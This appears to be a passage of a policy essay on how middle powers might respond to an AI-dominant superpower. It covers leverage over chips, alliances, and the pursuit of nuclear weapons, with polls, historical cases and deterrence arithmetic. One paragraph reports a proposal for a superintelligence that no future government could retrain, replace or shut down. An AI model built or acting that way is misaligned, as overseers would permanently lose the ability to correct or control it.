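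Suppose a middle power gives these four conditions chances of 60, 80, 80 and 70 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The wager then has about a 27 percent chance of succeeding. But a war or a loss of control would probably ruin neutral countries too, so those risks are a poor reason to stay neutral. The choice of patron matters mainly for the first and last conditions, which on these numbers have a 42 percent chance of both holding.

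The argument in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* rests on three strong assumptions: that access to AI will decide nearly everything, that the leader's advantage will keep growing once AI automates its own research, and that no international agreement will stop the race. If rivals copy quickly, or keep nuclear forces that the leader cannot destroy, the race may have no final winner. Joining a superpower would then be much like joining an alliance today, and the junior partner could still threaten to leave.

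Middle powers have some leverage before the race ends. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or the machines that make them, though *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects superpowers to replace these suppliers within a few years. The paper also considers whether smaller nuclear powers could use nuclear threats to stop AI development, but it judges such threats unreliable because the red lines would be vague and crossing them would mean all-out war.

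An essay in Forethought's newsletter proposes a harder bargain. Middle powers would help the United States against China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, and would be willing to sell their chips to China if Washington refused the deal. They would also host data centres and invest in AI companies, so that cutting them off would hurt the United States. The essay also suggests giving allies a way to destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. That threat would be hard to believe, because a country without nuclear weapons would be attacking the strongest nuclear power.

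Other states want to avoid fully committing to one side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments and align with different powers on different issues. Chatham House argues that the United Arab Emirates joined the American side without becoming a vassal because it had money and energy that American companies needed. A poorer country without those resources would have less to bargain with. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that countries build advanced AI together, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. According to Forethought's essay, middle powers would struggle to catch up with the United States. A few governments might seek their own nuclear weapons.

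Forethought's essay describes a fallback for middle powers that lose their leverage: they could press the United States to build its superintelligence so that it would refuse to help conquer or control them. The United States might consider this a small sacrifice, since it could still grow as rich as it liked. But the arrangement would be binding only if no future government could retrain the AI, replace it or shut it down. The United States would have to hand over military power permanently, and its allies would have to verify that it could never take that power back.

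## Acquiring nuclear weapons as protection against an AI leader

A state that doubts its patron would protect it, or that never had a patron, could try to build its own nuclear weapons. North Korea did so with a tiny economy. The dangerous years are those after other governments can see that the state wants the bomb and before it has one that would survive an attack.

### Why states want the bomb

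In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) sorts the explanations into three models. In the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons because it faces a serious military threat that it can't meet in any other way. Each new nuclear power then frightens the next, as China's bomb frightened India and India's frightened Pakistan. In the domestic politics model, the weapons serve scientists, officers or politicians who gain from the programme. In the norms model, they are a symbol of being a modern state, like a national airline.

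The motives are hard to separate. South Africa built six bombs, and President F. W. de Klerk later said they were meant to deter Soviet expansion, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. But Sagan points out that the research began in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* replies that domestic politics and norms respond to threats, so they can't replace the security model.

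Fear of a dominant AI power fits the security model well. A lagging state couldn't match the leader's drones or cyberweapons, and it would have little reason to trust the leader's promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if states believe advanced AI brings decisive power, they have a reason to go to war to keep it from an adversary. A small state would lose that war, so a nuclear deterrent might look like its next best option. Prestige could become a weaker motive for acquiring nuclear weapons if governments came to see advanced AI as the mark of a great power instead.

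Still, fear has seldom been enough for a state to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) count more than two dozen states that have had a military nuclear programme, only ten of which built a weapon.

### Who gets to finish

Debs and Monteiro argue that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build nuclear weapons. It is willing if the extra security is worth more than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if its adversaries can't credibly threaten a preventive attack, and that threat is credible when they would be better off attacking than living with a new nuclear power.

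Military weakness makes a state more willing to seek nuclear weapons but gives it less opportunity to get them. Debs and Monteiro find no case in which a weak state that faced a dire threat and had no protector got the bomb. An AI lead would put many more states in that position. Suppose the leader would lose 50 units if a state got the bomb, because it could no longer dictate terms to that state, and would lose 80 in a war to prevent this. The leader then leaves the state alone. If AI cuts the loss from war to 20, the leader attacks, or the state expects an attack and stops seeking the bomb.

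A strong ally can give a state the opportunity to acquire nuclear weapons by making an attack on it too risky, but an ally that reliably protects everything the state cares about also removes its motive to acquire them. The states most likely to acquire nuclear weapons are therefore strong states and those with an ally they only partly trust.

American allies that sought nuclear weapons because they feared an American AI lead would need the United States to shield their weapons programmes, even though they were arming against it. Washington has stopped allies from building nuclear weapons before. In the 1970s, it pressed South Korea into dropping a secret programme by threatening the alliance. An AI leader could also threaten to withhold models and chips.

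### From a decision to a protected arsenal

In 1996, Sagan cited an estimate that about thirty countries could build nuclear weapons in a crash programme. Analysts call such countries latent nuclear states, and Japan and South Korea are the usual examples. Public estimates of how long either would need to build a first weapon range from less than a year to about five years. A Japanese government study leaked in 2006 estimated that a prototype warhead would take three to five years to build. Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, said in 2023 that his country could build a nuclear weapon within perhaps a year.

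A first weapon is a long way from a second-strike capability, though. The times below are rough, and some of the steps can overlap.

| Step | Position of Japan and South Korea | Rough time | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Both belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires three months' notice to leave | Months | Public debate, or inspectors having to go home |
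| Fissile material | Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium; South Korea has no plant for making weapons material | Months for Japan, a year or more for South Korea | Missing material or new construction |
| Weapon | Both have the engineers | Under a year to a few years | Unusual purchases, or a test |
| Delivery | South Korea has ballistic missiles; Japan has space rockets | One to several years | Flight tests |
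| Survivable basing | South Korea already has submarines that fire conventional ballistic missiles | A few years for mobile launchers, often over a decade for submarines | Shipyards, garrisons and patrols |

Britain took 16 years to get from its first bomb test in 1952 to missile submarine patrols in 1968, and France took 12, from 1960 to 1972. Both had American protection in the meantime. If the AI leader is far away, the need for long-range missiles adds to the delay. North Korea first flew a missile with intercontinental range 11 years after its first nuclear test.

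The longer a secret weapons programme takes, the more likely the leader is to discover it if it is looking. If the leader has a 30 percent chance of discovering a programme in any year, a one-year programme has a 70 percent chance of staying secret and a five-year programme has a 17 percent chance. If AI doubles the yearly chance of discovery to 60 percent, those chances fall to 40 percent and 1 percent. Debs and Monteiro say that no state facing a credible threat of preventive attack has escaped it by finishing a bomb undetected, and they think better surveillance makes it very unlikely that any state will in future.

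A state that waited until the AI leader was plainly dominant would probably be too late. Pimpale estimates that a disarming capability would take two to five years, and many nuclear weapons programmes would take at least that long. Governments therefore have a reason to start early, or to hedge by getting closer to a weapon without building one. Hedging costs less and can be legal, but an adversary may attack a state for being close to the bomb.

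### What past cases teach

Many people conclude from recent history that states without nuclear weapons get attacked. Madajian (2026), in *Washington’s War in Iran Will Encourage Nuclear Proliferation*, says the attacks on Iran have proved it. Perkovich (2026), in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, thinks each of the usual examples is more complicated.

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, eight years before NATO helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But Perkovich argues that Libya had no ability to make nuclear weapons. It gave up only the hope of a deterrent, and continuing the programme for years might have brought an attack sooner.

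Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union. Under the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, it agreed to give them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) says the full-scale invasion would have been unlikely if Ukraine had had nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that Ukraine would have had serious trouble operating and controlling them. Perkovich says Ukraine had no choice but to give up the warheads, because Russia would plausibly have attacked to take them back. Both could be right, since a working deterrent might have prevented the 2022 invasion, but trying to create one might have started a war in the 1990s.

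North Korea succeeded in acquiring nuclear weapons, even though Bill Clinton came to the brink of war over its programme in 1994. Perkovich argues that the programme survived because North Korea had obtained plutonium before anyone noticed and could have devastated Seoul even without nuclear weapons. Few other states could make a similar threat to deter an attack while they built a bomb.

Iran spent years close to the bomb without building one. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026, both times while negotiations were under way. Perkovich concludes that an adversary of either country that seeks nuclear weapons can expect sanctions, sabotage and finally bombing, and won't get a usable deterrent. The popular lesson that having nuclear weapons protects a state is probably still right, but trying to get them is dangerous.

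### Whether bombing a programme works

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme, which lasted until Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have restarted its programme. The outcome of such a strike probably depends on how much of the programme the attacker can find and whether the target has the money and will to rebuild.

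In Iran, the attackers destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of much of what remained. Iran had declared a new plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. On November 19, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

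CFR's *Better Than Nothing Deals* argues that military strikes are not decisive, and notes that negotiators still had to deal with Iran's 440 kilograms of fissile material. That would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The attacks may also have made Iran more willing to build nuclear weapons. Chatham House cites reports that prominent regime figures now want to leave the NPT and develop the bomb.

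### The debates in late 2026

South Koreans are the most openly interested in having their own nuclear weapons. The Asan Institute describes a debate among those who want them, those who want American nuclear weapons returned to the country, and those who want only the ability to build their own quickly.

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Asan, March 2025 | 76 percent of South Koreans for their own weapons |
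| Asan, April 2026 | 80 percent for their own weapons; 60 percent for the return of American ones |
| Gallup Korea, August 2026 | 65 percent for, 30 percent against |
| Korea Institute for National Unification, 2023 | 60 percent for, falling to 36–37 percent if sanctions follow |

Some of the gap between the two 2026 polls may come from how the pollsters counted undecided people. Asan's answers in 2025 added up to 100 percent, while 5 percent of Gallup's respondents took neither side, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Leaving those people out raises Gallup's figure only to 68 percent, so the wording of the questions probably matters too.

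South Korean public support for nuclear weapons is also weaker than it appears. The 2023 result, from The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*, suggests that many people want the bomb only if getting it has no consequences. The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) found that 97 percent support the American alliance, which a weapons programme could endanger. According to The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026), 71 percent of Americans oppose a South Korean bomb. *Breaking Bad*, a survey of South Korean officials and experts, found that only a minority wanted nuclear weapons, but 51 percent of opponents would change their minds if the American commitment failed.

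If one country acquires nuclear weapons, others could become more likely to do the same. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports an American survey suggesting that if either Japan or South Korea went nuclear, support for doing so could rise rapidly in the other. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said his country would get a bomb if Iran did.

Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that the country should seek modern capabilities related to nuclear weapons, though he did not announce a programme. Al Majalla's *Did Trump's war on Iran make nuclear proliferation more likely?* raises the possibility of German and Polish nuclear weapons in a future European deterrent. Germany would first have to break or renegotiate its promise in the 1990 reunification treaty not to have nuclear weapons.

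These debates are about North Korea, China, Russia, Iran and American reliability. None of the polls asked about AI, so they show only how people respond when they doubt their protection. Past predictions that countries would rush to build nuclear weapons have also failed. The Star's *The bombing of Iran may teach an unwelcome lesson on nuclear weapons* (2025) notes that the arms race experts predicted in the Middle East has yet to happen.

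### What AI would change

AI would probably help states trying to stop a nuclear weapons programme more than states trying to complete one. It could search satellite pictures, shipping records and intercepted messages for signs of a hidden plant, and find ways to sabotage the equipment inside. The IAEA's uncertainty over Isfahan is only weak evidence against this, because the IAEA is not a spy agency and the American or Israeli government may know more.

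In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that advanced AI might begin to widen access to nuclear capabilities, or at least to radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. AI could replace some missing experts, but a state would still need fissile material and the industrial plant to produce it, which inspectors and satellites look for. AI might help a latent nuclear state more with missiles, decoys and camouflage than with building the weapon itself. But if the state relied on the AI leader's models, the leader could monitor its queries or cut off its access.

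Rival AI powers might also cooperate to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that the United States and the Soviet Union came to see a common interest in doing so. If the United States and China did the same, a small state would have trouble finding a patron to protect its nuclear programme.

### Whether ten weapons would be enough

Suppose a state overcomes these obstacles and has ten single-warhead missiles. The table applies the earlier arithmetic for first strikes and missile defence to this force. The calculation assumes that the defence stops each surviving missile 95 percent of the time and that every attempt succeeds or fails independently. It also assumes that the leader loses 10 by striking and 300 from any retaliation, the figure used earlier for losing one city.

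| Chance that the strike destroys each missile | Chance that nothing lands, without defence | Prize needed to justify a strike | Chance that nothing lands, with defence | Prize needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2,600 | 90% | 43 |
| 95% | 60% | 218 | 98% | 18 |
| 99% | 90% | 43 | 99.5% | 12 |

If the strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each missile, it destroys all ten 60 percent of the time, whereas it had almost no chance of destroying all 400 targets in the earlier example. The missiles in a small arsenal are also more likely to share a weakness, because they may all be of one type, under one commander and in one part of the country.

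Ten weapons could still deter a leader with little to gain. A leader that valued a change of government at 10 shouldn't strike in any of these cases, though in the bottom right of the table this is almost entirely because of the losses from the strike itself. A leader that valued it at 50 would be deterred only if it lacked a good defence and expected to miss more than about one missile in a hundred. Fearon claims that nuclear weapons keep a poor state safe from invasion if they can survive a first strike, which is the last condition a new arsenal would meet.

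The owner could improve its odds by hiding a few weapons well, threatening the AI leader's nearby bases and allies, or letting officers fire if they lost contact with the capital. The last option would be especially dangerous for an inexperienced nuclear power with poor warning sensors. Even ten well-hidden weapons would protect little besides the state's survival.
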